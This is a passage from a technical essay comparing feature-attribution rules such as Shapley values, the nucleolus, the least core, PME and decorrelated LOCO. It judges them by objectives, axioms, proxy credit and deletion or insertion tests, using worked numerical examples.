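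Minimising the largest complaint is probably not a suitable objective for the retail forecaster that Delbianco and Tohmé analysed. Moving from the Shapley value to the nucleolus lowers the largest complaint from 0.790 to 0.608 and changes profit margin's share from −0.011 to −0.197. The worst-off coalition consists of store, product, discount, unit cost and sales channel. Adding its complaint to its shares gives a value of about 1.36, so the forecasts vary more when only these five features vary than when all fifteen do. But price, cost and margin are linearly dependent in the data, so cost can't vary while the other two stay fixed at their averages, and the coalition values with the most influence on the nucleolus therefore come from orders that could not exist.

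Their mobile-phone example has a different problem, which is that it compares two different quantities. Customer rating, storage and battery together explain 0.905 of the variance in a linear model's price predictions, while their SHAP shares sum to 0.856. Those shares are average absolute contributions to individual predictions, rescaled to sum to one. Delbianco and Tohmé call the gap a justified objection because the three features could divide their value so that each gained, and the main camera, which has a SHAP share of 0.126, would have no adequate counter-offer. The objection holds only if one reads the SHAP shares as a division of variance.

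### Objectives designed for interpretation

Il Idrissi and colleagues warn that several central ideas in cooperative game theory may be irrelevant or misleading for interpreting models. They suggest designing allocations specifically for interpretation instead. An objective could be based on what the reader wants to find out, such as whether a feature does harm that an average would hide.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, use the least core for this. They study image regions that lower the score of the correct class when added to the rest of the image, which they call contextual distractors. In one experiment, a red marker appears on every dog picture in the training data and on some of the cat pictures, so it may count against "cat". Let D be the distractor, C the rest of the image and ε the largest complaint in the least core. The complaint of C can't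 exceed ε, and the shares of C and D sum to v(all), so

s(D) ≤ v(all) − v(C) + ε.

If adding D to an otherwise full image does harm greater than ε, D's share must be negative, even if D helps a lot in mostly empty images. The Shapley value has no such limit because it averages D's effect over those images too.

The least core usually contains many allocations, so choosing one requires a second objective. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) gives an example with four useful players, who contribute 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors, who contribute 5 each. The group also gets a bonus of 60 if all four useful players are present without a distractor. The useful players are worth 100 by themselves, and adding both distractors reduces the total to 50.

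| Choice | Useful players | Distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 7, 9, 13, 15 | 3, 3 |
| Least core, as the solver returned it | 6, 8, 12, 44 | 5, −25 |
| Least core, smallest sum of squares | 17.5 each | −10, −10 |
| Nucleolus | 13.5, 15.5, 19.5, 21.5 | −10, −10 |

In all the least-core rows, ε is 30, so the distractors' total can't exceed −50 + 30 = −20. Minimising the sum of squares favours equal shares, since no other allocation in the least core can Lorenz-dominate the result. It also removes the real differences among the useful players, which the nucleolus keeps.

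The distractors' Shapley shares are positive partly because the example treats them as two players. If we merge them into one, that player lowers the value by 50 when it joins last, which happens one time in five, and raises it by 10 otherwise. Its Shapley share is then −2, whereas the separate shares sum to +6. The least core gives −20 either way, which favours it here, although merging features did change the nucleolus in the logical model.

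Kera and colleagues also propose a smoothed objective that replaces the largest complaint with a weighted combination of all complaints. A parameter called the temperature controls how strongly the largest ones dominate. As it approaches zero, the result approaches the nucleolus. At very high temperatures, only the spread of the complaints matters, and minimising it is the same as least squares with equal weights. In the logical model, the share of x1 therefore falls from 1 towards 2/3 as the temperature rises, and is about 0.94 at a temperature of 0.1. The analyst has to choose the temperature, which sets the balance between the worst-case and average-case objectives.

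Li and colleagues use inclusion AUC, an objective for readers who need only a ranking. It adds features from the highest-ranked to the lowest and sums the coalition values at each step, so a ranking scores higher when the features that raise the value come early. They construct two four-feature value functions, and the Shapley ranking is the best possible for each. For the sum of the two functions, the Shapley ranking scores −30, the worst of all 24 rankings, while the best scores 0.

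That is a strong argument against using Shapley values to maximise inclusion AUC, but the objective does not depend on the sizes of the shares. In the logical model, the Shapley value and the nucleolus get the same score because both rank x1 first. The methods that Li and colleagues propose also give up efficiency. For this model, their squared-error version gives (0.75, 0.25, 0.25). These shares sum to 1.25, so they do not divide the output.

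An analyst can also choose the orders in which features join, and state the reasons for that choice. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines rules about which features must come first with a priority weight for each feature. A feature with a higher weight tends to join later. If there are no such rules and x2 and x3 each have a weight of 1, then giving x1 a weight of 1 produces the Shapley value, and a weight of about 0.30 produces the equal split. As x1's weight grows, the allocation approaches (1, 0, 0). Trust or legal risk might justify particular weights, but the method does not derive them from a cost function.

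In 2025, Il Idrissi and colleagues proposed doing that with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material from sources to destinations at the lowest total cost. Here, the dividends would be the material, moved from coalitions to features. The cost would reflect how undesirable it is to assign part of a coalition's dividend to a particular feature. They gave no cost function and wrote that such approaches "have yet to be explored in the literature".

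Standard optimal transport fixes how much arrives at each destination, but here those amounts are the shares we are trying to find. If we leave them free, each dividend goes entirely to the member with the lowest cost, so the costs alone determine the allocation. A penalty for uneven splits would spread each dividend more evenly among its members, but with equal costs it would give the Shapley value again.

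When dividends are negative, a sensible penalty can also produce a bad allocation. Suppose that in the proxy example we penalize assigning any part of a shared dividend to X3, because the model does not use X3. The only shared dividend is −0.405, so the plan with the lowest penalty assigns all of it to X1. X3 then keeps 0.405, the top of its range. To give X3 zero, we would have to reward assigning the shared dividend to X3, which the penalty was meant to discourage.

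Nobody appears to have carried out the proposal yet. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses optimal transport for feature attribution, but not to split dividends. Its method adds up the model's responses along a path from a reference input to the input being explained, and uses optimal transport to choose that path.

Even a successful version would leave the costs to be justified, and optimality alone is a weak reason to choose a rule. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule solves some least-squares problem. Their proof takes the rule's own output as the target and minimises the distance to it. The same method works for any rule, including one that gives everything to the first column of the spreadsheet. Each objective does rank the allocations, but two analysts who disagree about the allocation can disagree about the objective instead. They can make progress if the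 objective describes something one of them needs to know, such as which single change would switch the output off.

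## Choosing by axioms

An axiom in this field is a property that an allocation rule must have for every value function. Instead of scoring individual allocations, an analyst can list the properties that any acceptable rule should have and see which rules remain. Shapley proved in 1953 that four properties leave exactly one rule, and people who use the Shapley value to explain models usually cite this theorem. The four axioms are:

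- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole quantity.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: the shares for the sum of two value functions are the sums of the shares for each.

The proof shows why each coalition's dividend is split equally among its members. Any value function is a sum of pieces, one per coalition. The piece for coalition A is worth A's dividend when all of A's members are present, and nothing otherwise. The members of A are interchangeable within that piece, so by symmetry they get equal shares. All other features are null players and get zero, so by efficiency the members' shares add up to the whole dividend. By additivity, a feature's total allocation is the sum of its shares across all the pieces.

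In the proxy example, the only non-zero piece with more than one member is the −0.405 for X1 and X3, and splitting it equally between them gives the Shapley effects.

Additivity restricts the shares most here. In the full table of coalition values, no two features are interchangeable and none is a null player, so symmetry and the null player axiom don't restrict the shares, and even (0, 0, 1) satisfies both. X1 and X3 are interchangeable only in the piece worth −0.405, and additivity requires us to split that piece without considering what else the two features do. Anyone who thinks X1 should be treated differently because it explains more on its own has to reject additivity, as both proportional rules do.

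### What the axioms mean for features

The best argument for symmetry is that a value function contains no information about features except what they add to coalitions. If two features always add the same amount, any difference in their shares would have to come from something outside the value function, such as the order of the columns. But analysts often have relevant outside information, such as that one feature causes the other or that the model reads only one of them, and symmetry requires equal shares regardless.

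The null player axiom is harder to dispute, since nothing in the table supports giving credit to a feature that never adds anything. But the axiom applies to the value function, not the model, so a proxy can still receive credit.

The case for additivity is strongest for predictions. A random forest averages the predictions of its decision trees. Both conditional and interventional values are linear in the model, so the forest's value function is the average of the trees' value functions. Additivity then makes the forest's shares the average of the trees' shares. Proportional rules don't guarantee this. Suppose that in one tree x1 adds 3 alone, x2 adds 1 alone and the two together add 8, while in another tree these numbers are 1, 3 and 0. Proportional division gives (6, 2) for the first tree and (0, 0) for the second, which average to (3, 1), but it gives (2, 2) when applied to the average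 of the two trees. The Shapley value gives (2, 2) whether the averaging is done before or after the division.

This argument does not carry over to variance. If one model is X1 and another is X3, each has a variance of 1, but at ρ = 0.9 their sum has a variance of 3.8. Adding the two variance tables gives 2, which is the total variance of two separate outputs, not the variance of the combined model. An engineer studying several outputs of one simulation might want that total, but someone interpreting a single model has no second table to add. The proof also needs the rule to allocate the piece worth −0.405 as a separate table, and no model can have that table because explained variance is never negative.

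Bokati, Kosheleva and colleagues argue in *Why Shapley Value and Its Variants Are Useful in Machine Learning* (2022) that additivity is natural in cooperative games but not in machine learning. Without additivity, the theorem no longer singles out one rule. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that for each of symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity, some rule violates that axiom but satisfies the other two.

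### Strong monotonicity

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without additivity. He replaced additivity with strong monotonicity, which requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every coalition under one value function as under another, its share under the first must be at least as large. The Shapley value is the only allocation rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, efficiency and symmetry.

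Strong monotonicity is easier to relate to models because it concerns changes to a model. Suppose a model computes f = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), with missing features set to 0. It outputs 1 with either feature alone and 4 with both, so the Shapley value and proportional division both give (2, 2). Adding 2·x2 to the model changes the outputs to 1 for x1 alone, 3 for x2 alone and 6 for both, but x1 still adds 1 when it joins first and 3 when it joins second. Its Shapley share stays at 2, while its proportional share falls to 1.5.

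I find this the most persuasive axiomatic argument for the Shapley value, because a reader could easily take the lower share to mean the model now relies less on x1. The argument is less persuasive when shares are percentages of a total, since we expect one percentage to fall when another feature's contribution grows.

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP in 2017, called this property consistency and claimed that it made symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) shows that it does not. A simple counterexample is the rule that always adds features in the order 1, 2, 3, so that each feature's share is one of its own marginal contributions and can't fall if all of them rise. This rule is efficient and monotone, and it gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) in the proxy example. An analyst who rejects symmetry because of causal knowledge can therefore keep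 efficiency and monotonicity.

Other rules also have uniqueness theorems. Herin and colleagues describe two theorems that differ in one condition. The Shapley value is the only efficient rule under which removing either of two features changes the other's share by the same amount, a condition called balanced contributions. The proportional value, which PME applies to the dual game, is the only efficient rule under which removing either feature changes the other's share by the same proportion.

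The proxy example illustrates both conditions. Without X3, X1 would get 0.5, and without X1, X3 would get 0.405. When both are present, the Shapley value subtracts 0.2025 from each amount, while the proportional value applied to v multiplies each by about 0.55. Choosing between the two theorems is therefore much the same as choosing directly between equal and proportional division.

### Whether a proxy should receive credit

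X3 is not a null player under the conditional value function, because it explains 0.405 of the variance by itself. It is not a null player in the dual game either, because removing it after X1 is gone reduces the explained variance by 0.405, although removing it while X1 is present changes nothing. The Shapley value can therefore give X3 a share without breaking any axiom. Exclusion, the property that a feature the model does not use gets zero, is a separate requirement.

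Cho and Joseph call credit for such proxies "undesirable", and Kumar and colleagues report that Merrick and Taly consider it paradoxical. In practice, such credit can mislead people who use allocations to find out what a model depends on. An engineer who sees that X3 has a share of 0.2025 might pay to measure it more precisely, even though the model would give the same output without it.

The defence is that X3 carries information about the output. Iooss and Prieur present Shapley effects as a way to divide the joint contribution of correlated inputs. Kumar and colleagues cite Adler and others, who argue that a feature can influence a model indirectly, through other features that predict it. Their example is redlining, where a lender uses an apparently neutral input, such as an applicant's neighbourhood, that stands in for race. A measure that satisfies exclusion would assign race zero if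 race was not an input to the model, even if the model's decisions correlated strongly with race.

Both sides are right about what they want to measure, but the defence has trouble justifying the particular number. X3 alone has a value of 0.405, which is the information it carries about the output. Its Shapley effect is half of that because X1 carries the same information, and adding more proxies would change the fraction. Someone who wants to know how closely the output follows race would learn more from the value of race alone.

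Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of a feature can also change the shares of the others. Suppose a model multiplies two independent, mean-zero inputs, A and B. The inputs explain the output fully together but not at all alone, so each gets 0.5. If we add a column C identical to B, the Shapley value gives A 0.667 and B and C 0.167 each. B and C together now get less than B did before, although the predictions have not changed. PME keeps A's share at 0.5 in this case and gives B and C 0.25 each. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore reach different numbers because only one listed a redundant column.

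A separate line of criticism uses a stricter idea of relevance. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it appears in none of the irreducible sets of feature values that guarantee that prediction. The paper proves that, for any number of variables, there are Boolean functions for which Shapley values rank an irrelevant feature above a relevant one. Irrelevance in this sense differs from exclusion, because the model may well use an irrelevant feature.

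For example, suppose a lender approves applicants only if they have both a high income and a clean payment record. Half the applicants meet each condition, independently of the other. An applicant with a low income and a clean record is refused. The low income guarantees the refusal, so the record is irrelevant in this sense. The Shapley value gives income −0.375 and the record +0.125. The record's nonzero value is not obviously an error, since a clean record does raise the chance of approval when we don't know the income.

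*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggests that such results arise because the Shapley value counts every coalition, including some that should not count in an explanation. That is a good reason to ask which coalitions matter, but it is a reason to abandon the Shapley value only if the reader wants to know what guarantees a prediction.

### Removing correlation from the measure

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, reject the Shapley axioms for statistical models and propose others. They ask why a measure should depend on all submodels when most of them predict badly. They also question the efficiency axiom, seeing no reason for importance to be additive when features interact. They doubt that a feature with ten times the Shapley value of another is ten times as important.

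Their starting point is LOCO (leave out covariates), the increase in squared prediction error when we drop a feature. This is the total effect before we divide by the variance of the output, so in the proxy example it is 0.19 for X1, 1 for X2 and 0 for X3. X1 and X2 have the same coefficient in the model, but X1 scores much lower because X3 can partly replace it. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this correlation distortion, and they propose three axioms to rule it out:

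- Functional dependence: a feature's importance is zero if and only if the regression function does not depend on it.
- Correlation free: importance does not depend on how the feature is related to the others.
- Linear agreement: in a linear model, a feature's importance is its squared coefficient.

They accept that linear agreement is debatable and say their main points do not need it.

Their decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three. It measures what LOCO would be if the feature W were independent of the other features Z:

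ψ(W) = E[(μ(W, Z) − μ0(Z))²] / Var(W).

Here μ is the regression function, μ0(Z) is its average over W with Z fixed, and the expectation is taken with W and Z drawn independently of each other. For X1 in the proxy example, the difference inside the square is X1, so ψ = 1. ψ is also 1 for X2 and 0 for X3, at every correlation below 1.

These scores are not an allocation, because no measure that ignores correlation can add up to a variance that depends on it. They sum to the variance of X1 + X2, which is 2, but they would also sum to 2 for the model X1 + X3, whose variance is 2 + 2ρ.

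Decorrelated LOCO also has problems, and Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction "a Faustian bargain". Like interventional values, it depends on how the fitted model extrapolates to combinations that are rare in the data. At ρ = 0.9, it weights the combination X1 = 1 and X3 = −1 about 3,500 times as heavily as the real distribution does. They also simulated an outcome of 5W plus noise, with another feature close to 3W². The joint distribution had large empty regions, and decorrelated LOCO came out much too low.

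Decorrelated LOCO is also harder to estimate than LOCO. Under suitable smoothness conditions, LOCO's bias depends on the square of the error in the fitted regression, so it shrinks quickly as the fit improves. The bias of decorrelated LOCO is proportional to the error itself. A correction exists in principle, but it requires estimating the density of the features, and it works worst when correlation is strong, which is when the measure would be most useful.

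With perfectly correlated features, the data do not determine decorrelated LOCO, and any confidence interval would be infinitely long. Verdinelli and Wasserman prefer this to the Shapley value's result. If a model uses one feature and the data contain nine exact copies of it, the Shapley value assigns each of the ten a tenth of the variance, and a reader might conclude that none of them matters much.

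Their result is less reliable for the reverse case, where the model uses every feature except X1 and all d features are identical. They give X1's Shapley value as γ²d², where γ is the coefficient on each of the other features. With d = 3 and γ = 1, that is 9, which exceeds the total variance of 4. The efficiency and symmetry axioms instead give γ²(d − 1)²/d, or 1.33, so X1 still gets substantial credit, as they claim.

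They recommend a normalised LOCO for general use, rather than decorrelated LOCO or the Shapley value. It divides a feature's LOCO by the variance in that feature that the other features leave unexplained. For X1 this is 0.19/0.19 = 1, so normalised LOCO also gives (1, 1, 0) here, without extrapolating. In nonlinear models, correlation still distorts it somewhat. They allow that Shapley values may be useful in computer experiments where the user controls the input distribution, the setting in which Shapley effects originated.

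### Five conditions that conflict

The proxy example can show that some of the properties people want are incompatible. What follows is a calculation for this example and not a theorem from the literature. Suppose we want a rule that satisfies five conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to 1.
- Constant contribution: a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount.
- Exclusion: an unused feature gets zero, provided that no input is an exact function of the others.
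- Symmetry: interchangeable features get equal shares.
- Continuity: a small change in the coalition values causes only a small change in the shares.

X2 adds 0.5 to the value of every coalition it joins, whatever the correlation, so its share is 0.5. For any ρ below 1, however close, the exclusion axiom sets X3's share to zero, and the efficiency axiom then leaves 0.5 for X1. The shares are therefore (0.5, 0.5, 0).

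At ρ = 1, X1 and X3 are identical. Each explains 0.5 alone and brings the total to 1 when it joins X2, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency then makes the allocation (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). As ρ approaches 1, v(3) = ρ²/2 rises smoothly to 0.5 and v(23) rises smoothly to 1, but the shares must jump by 0.5 in L1 distance at ρ = 1, which violates continuity.

We need the condition on X2. Without it, we could rescale the total effects to sum to one, and the resulting shares would satisfy the other four conditions in this example. In fact, dropping any one of the five is enough to resolve the conflict here:

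| Condition dropped | Rule | Shares at ρ = 0.9 | Shares as ρ approaches 1 | Shares at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Shapley effects | (0.2975, 0.5, 0.2025) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |
| Continuity | PME | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) |
| Symmetry | Asymmetric, X1 before X3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Constant contribution | Total effects, rescaled | (0.16, 0.84, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
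| Efficiency | Total effects | (0.095, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) |

Rescaling the total effects looks like the worst of these, because it ends up assigning all the variance to X2, which explains only half of it. The asymmetric rule avoids the jump, but only because someone has specified which feature comes first.

Exclusion causes large differences in allocation well before ρ reaches 1, so removing exact copies, though easy, does not solve the problem raised by PME's jump. When ρ = 0.9999, the difference between the outputs of the models X1 + X2 and X3 + X2 has a variance of 0.0002, or 0.01 per cent of the variance of either output. Any efficient rule that satisfies exclusion and constant contribution must still give (0.5, 0.5, 0) to the first model and (0, 0.5, 0.5) to the second. The L1 distance between these allocations is 1, compared with only 0.0002 for the two models' Shapley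 effects.

Whether that sensitivity is a fault depends on the purpose. If X1 is an applicant's sex and X3 is a near-perfect proxy for it, a court may care which one the model uses, even though the decisions are almost the same either way. Someone who wants to know what information the output contains would have no reason to treat the models differently.

Sensitivity is a practical problem for anyone working from data alone. At ρ = 0.9999, the total effect of X1 is 0.0001 and that of X3 is zero, and an analyst has to tell these apart to decide which feature gets half the variance. At ρ = 1, as Cho and Joseph note for a similar example, we can't identify from the data which inputs the regression function uses. With access to the model, we could find out by changing one input at a time, as interventional value functions do.

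The analyst can also avoid the choice by treating X1 and X3 as one feature. The pair then gets 0.5 at every correlation under both Shapley effects and PME. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a similar approach for LOCO. They start with one feature, add the others in order of their correlation with it, and measure how the group's importance grows.

### Whether efficiency is enough

Il Idrissi and colleagues argued in 2025, under the heading "Efficiency is all you need", that efficiency is the critical property. Their argument is partly against the other axioms. They reason that the axioms govern only how a rule aggregates coalition values and so can't justify the value function. They think people adopted SHAP mainly because its shares add up to the prediction, and less because of the particular way it splits credit.

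Il Idrissi and colleagues are right that the Shapley axioms don't support the choice of a value function, but the axioms other than efficiency can still matter once we have chosen one. In the proxy example, efficiency alone permits (0, 0, 1), and they don't recommend allocations like that. They direct readers to the Weber and Harsanyi sets, where X2 always gets 0.5 because of the constant-contribution property, which efficiency does not imply. They also praise PME for giving nothing to the unused feature, which is an argument from exclusion.

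A weaker version of their claim is easier to defend. Efficiency may be the only property that every division needs, while the need for the others depends on what the division is for. That would explain why they can recommend PME for detecting unused features without claiming that exclusion is always desirable.

Verdinelli and Wasserman's objection applies even to this version, because a measure of importance need not divide a total among the inputs. If a model multiplies two independent inputs with mean zero, removing either one loses all the explained variance. If it adds two independent inputs with equal variance, removing either loses half. Shapley effects and PME both give (0.5, 0.5) for both models. An engineer deciding whether a system can tolerate the loss of one sensor needs to distinguish the two models, and can do so from the total effects, which are (1, 1) for the product and (0.5,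 0.5) for the sum.

If the reader does want a division, efficiency and constant contribution settle everything in the proxy example except how much of the remaining 0.5 goes to X3. Exclusion makes this amount zero, while symmetry and additivity together make it 0.2025. The choice between these axioms depends on whether the reader wants to know which inputs the model uses or which inputs predict its output.

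## Choosing by tests with a known answer or a defined task

An analyst who can't choose a rule by argument might try to choose one by experiment. Some researchers build a model whose important features they already know and score each allocation against that knowledge. Others use each allocation in a task, such as deleting the features it ranks highest, and score the result.

### Models with known inputs

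Herin and colleagues tested PME on models whose formulas they knew, including the one in the proxy example. If an analyst has already decided that unused features should get nothing, PME passes that test and Shapley effects fail. An analyst who hasn't decided learns little from the result, because X3's share is an error only if unused features should get nothing.

Another of their models, f = X1 + X1·X2, has no unused or correlated inputs. Both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so the output variance is 2, half from X1 alone and half from the interaction. Shapley effects split the interaction equally and give (0.75, 0.25). Here PME divides the variance in proportion to what is lost by removing each input, which is all of it for X1 and half for X2, and gives (0.67, 0.33). Knowing everything about this model doesn't tell us which division is right. Herin and colleagues themselves call the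 Shapley result sensible here. If the correlation between the inputs rises to 0.9, Shapley effects move to (0.53, 0.47) while PME stays the same. They count PME's stability as an advantage for someone who wants to understand the model itself.

Their next test uses the Ishigami function, a standard example in sensitivity analysis:

f = sin(X1) + 7·sin²(X2) + 0.1·X3⁴·sin(X1).

They added an unused input, X4, and varied its correlation with X1 from −0.99 to 0.99. At the extremes, X4's Shapley effect was as high as X1's, while its PME was zero throughout. X3 is independent of both X1 and X4, but its Shapley effect also changed with the correlation because X3 interacts with X1. The two rules give different results even when the inputs are independent. An exact calculation gives X1 and X3 shares of 15.3 and 4.2 per cent under Shapley effects, and 13.6 and 5.8 per cent under PME, and again the formula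 provides no reason to prefer either pair.

The most realistic test is a robot arm with four segments, fixed at the shoulder. The inputs are the segments' lengths, L1 to L4, and four angles, A1 to A4. The output is the distance from the shoulder to the end of the arm. The angles are strongly correlated, and each length is at most that of the segment before it. Herin and colleagues estimated both allocations from 2,000 simulated cases:

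| Input | Shapley effect | PME |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 35.4% | 48.0% |
| L2 | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| L3 | 9.0% | 4.2% |
| L4 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| A1 | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| A2 | 10.2% | 14.9% |
| A3 | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| A4 | 7.2% | 5.5% |

They conclude that PME discriminates better between correlated inputs. Its shares are more spread out, but that doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

This test does have one known answer, which they missed. The exact PME of A1 is zero, because A1 appears in the angle of every segment, so changing it rotates the whole arm about the shoulder and leaves the output distance unchanged. The estimate is 4.9 per cent, which puts A1 above two lengths that do affect the output. They find it reassuring that no input gets a share of zero, since every input enters the calculation.

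Although the exact rule satisfies exclusion, the estimate did not in this case, probably because of how the estimator works. It measures the loss from removing A1 by how much outputs vary among cases with similar values of the other seven inputs. With 2,000 cases in seven dimensions, even the nearest cases differ somewhat in those inputs, so their outputs vary too, and the estimator counts that variation as a loss.

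### What the PRIME experiments score

Cho and Joseph designed PRIME to reduce such errors. Their largest test of its selection step uses the Friedman function, in which five inputs determine the output, plus noise:

f = 10·sin(π·X1·X2) + 20·(X3 − 0.5)² + 10·X4 + 5·X5.

They added 95 unused inputs and tried three patterns of correlation, with sample sizes from 100 to 2,000. The score was the proportion of 50 datasets in which a method selected exactly the five used inputs. PRIME's selection step scored higher than four other selection methods under all three correlation patterns. The score doesn't depend on the shares, so someone who used the same selection step and then divided the variance equally among the selected inputs would get the same score.

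Another experiment shows that a method can also miss used inputs and still allocate accurately. Cho and Joseph took three engineering functions that use six, seven and eight inputs, and hid those inputs among 500. No method recovered all the used inputs in any run, and PRIME typically kept four or five. Its median allocation errors, measured as half the L1 distance from the exact PME, were still only 0.024, 0.023 and 0.012, because the inputs it missed had very small shares.

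A smaller Friedman test, with five used inputs and five correlated proxies, does score the shares. Across three sample sizes and three correlations, PRIME's average error was between 0.045 and 0.107, while an existing program for estimating PME from noisy data had errors between 0.29 and 0.84. This is good evidence that PRIME estimates PME more accurately. However, the test measures error against PME itself, so a perfect estimate of Shapley effects would score badly.

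To compare the rules more fairly, Cho and Joseph applied both to the same estimated coalition values and measured each against its own exact answer. The results below are for 200 observations and a correlation parameter of 0.5:

| How the coalition values were estimated | Error of PME | Error of Shapley effects | Proxies' total PME | Proxies' total Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linear fits | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.0001 | 0.107 |
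| Local averages, two points | 0.168 | 0.102 | 0.0006 | 0.138 |
| Local averages, large neighbourhoods | 0.440 | 0.180 | 0.0008 | 0.119 |

The exact totals for the proxies are 0 under PME and 0.097 under Shapley effects. PME gives the proxies almost no credit, even when the estimates are poor. But its overall error is larger in every row and grows much faster as the estimates get worse. An analyst with little data might therefore reasonably prefer Shapley effects, if both rules suit the purpose.

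The proxies are harder to exclude when they correlate more strongly with the inputs the model uses. At a correlation of 0.9, estimated PME assigned them 2.3 per cent of the variance with 100 observations and 1.2 per cent with 500, while exact Shapley values assign them a total of 37 per cent.

Real data provide no exact answer, so Cho and Joseph used engineering knowledge to check rankings for a dataset on concrete strength. PRIME ranked age and the water-to-binder ratio highest, as engineers would expect. They found it suspicious that a rival method ranked fly ash above cement. Such knowledge can help identify an implausible ranking, but it can't verify the shares. The median share of the water-to-binder ratio was 0.455 over 100 samples of 824 mixtures and 0.385 on all 1,030, and the engineering literature they cite gives no way to tell which is more accurate.

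### Why knowing the model doesn't fix the shares

The clearest case for PME is Cho and Joseph's variant of the proxy example, f = X1 + X2 + 0.001·X3. Shapley effects assign 0.2028 of the variance to X3, which looks like a mistake given its tiny coefficient, while PME assigns it 0.0000005.

It is a mistake if importance means the size of the coefficient, but even then the right share isn't settled. X3 should get 0.0000005, as PME gives it, if shares are proportional to the squared coefficients, but a thousand times more, 0.0005, if they are proportional to the coefficients themselves. Both targets use the same known formula. If importance means how much we can learn about the output from an input, 0.0000005 seems much too low, because X3 alone explains about 40 per cent of the variance.

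*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) has a similar difficulty with explanations of single predictions. The paper trains neural networks on three artificial classification tasks with 20 features, of which only five or six affect the label, and compares five attribution methods with "ground truth" shares. For the two nonlinear tasks, it computes these shares by multiplying each input by the true scoring function's slope with respect to that input. The method it proposes also multiplies inputs by slopes, after filtering out directions in which the network's slopes are mostly noise.

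The version without the filter did much worse, even though it shares a formula with the target. On one nonlinear task its average rank correlation with the target was 0.40, compared with 0.52 for the filtered method and 0.51 for SHAP. But the scores still depend on defining importance as input times slope, so even perfect Shapley values of the true function would score lower wherever they differed from it.

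In the linear task, even the data don't determine a feature's true share. Each of three classes has a score that is a weighted sum of the features, and the label is the class with the highest score. A feature's true share for a class depends on its weight in that class's score. If a feature had a weight of 1 in all three scores, it would raise or lower them together and never affect the label. A network could then predict the labels without using the feature, yet the feature's "true" share would not be zero. Katakam drew the weights at random, so exact equality is unlikely, but any part of the weights common to all three classes causes the same problem.

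The networks also fitted every training label, including the wrong ones produced by added noise, and they may have used irrelevant features to do so. If they did, a faithful explanation should give those features some credit, but the benchmark would count that credit as an error. Katakam reduces this risk by scoring only correctly classified cases, but a network can use an irrelevant feature and still get the case right.

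### A deletion test step by step

Tests with a defined task don't need a target allocation. A deletion test, for example, removes the features with the largest shares and measures how quickly the prediction changes. In the proxy model, f = X1 + X2, a case with x1 = 2, x2 = 0.8 and x3 = 2 has a prediction of 2.8, and the average prediction is 0. With conditional values and ρ = 0.9, the Shapley value gives (1.1, 0.8, 0.9), while the asymmetric rule that puts X1 before X3 gives (2, 0.8, 0). Both rank X1 first, but the second feature is X3 under the Shapley value and X2 under the asymmetric rule.

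1. Delete x1 by setting it to its average of 0. The output falls from 2.8 to 0.8 for both rankings.
2. Delete the second feature. The Shapley ranking deletes x3, and the output stays at 0.8. The asymmetric ranking deletes x2, and the output falls to 0.
3. Delete the last feature, which leaves the output at 0 for both.
4. Average the three drops from 2.8. The Shapley ranking scores (2 + 2 + 2.8)/3 = 2.27, and the asymmetric ranking scores (2 + 2.8 + 2.8)/3 = 2.53.

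The asymmetric rule scores better because its average drop is larger. But the first step created a very unusual case. When x3 = 2, the expected value of X1 is 1.8, and a value of 0 is more than four standard deviations below that.

We can avoid this by replacing each deleted feature with its expected value given the features that remain. Deleting x1 then lowers the output only to 2.6, because x3 still indicates that X1 is probably high. The Shapley value now does better on the test, because its ranking deletes x3 next and the output falls to 0.8, while the asymmetric ranking deletes x2 next and the output falls only to 1.8.

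An insertion test instead starts with all the features missing, restores them from the largest share to the smallest, and averages the outputs.

| Test | Replacement for missing features | Shapley value | Asymmetric rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, average drop | Average | 2.27 | 2.53 |
| Deletion, average drop | Expected value given the rest | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Insertion, average output | Average | 2.27 | 2.53 |
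| Insertion, average output | Expected value given the rest | 2.27 | 2.53 |

Every row uses the same allocations and model, but the winner depends on the replacement. With expected values, it also depends on whether the test deletes features or inserts them. An analyst who can't decide whether x3 deserves credit therefore faces the same decision when designing the test.

The test also ignores the sizes of the shares. An allocation of (2.7, 0, 0.1) would get the same scores as the Shapley value here because it ranks the features in the same order.

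In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) propose a way to choose what to replace features with when testing models that read documents. They replace 10 to 80 per cent of the features at random and measure how far the model's accuracy falls. For each type of input, they keep the replacement that causes the smallest fall. They reason that every replacement removes information, so a larger fall probably means that the model is reacting to unfamiliar inputs. This is sensible if all the candidates remove about the same amount of information. Otherwise the procedure favours replacements that remove too little. Leaving the features unchanged, for example, would cause no fall.

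### Retraining after deletion

Researchers can also avoid unfamiliar inputs by training a new model without the deleted features. The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Retraining changes what the test measures, since the new model can use proxies for the deleted features that the old one ignored.

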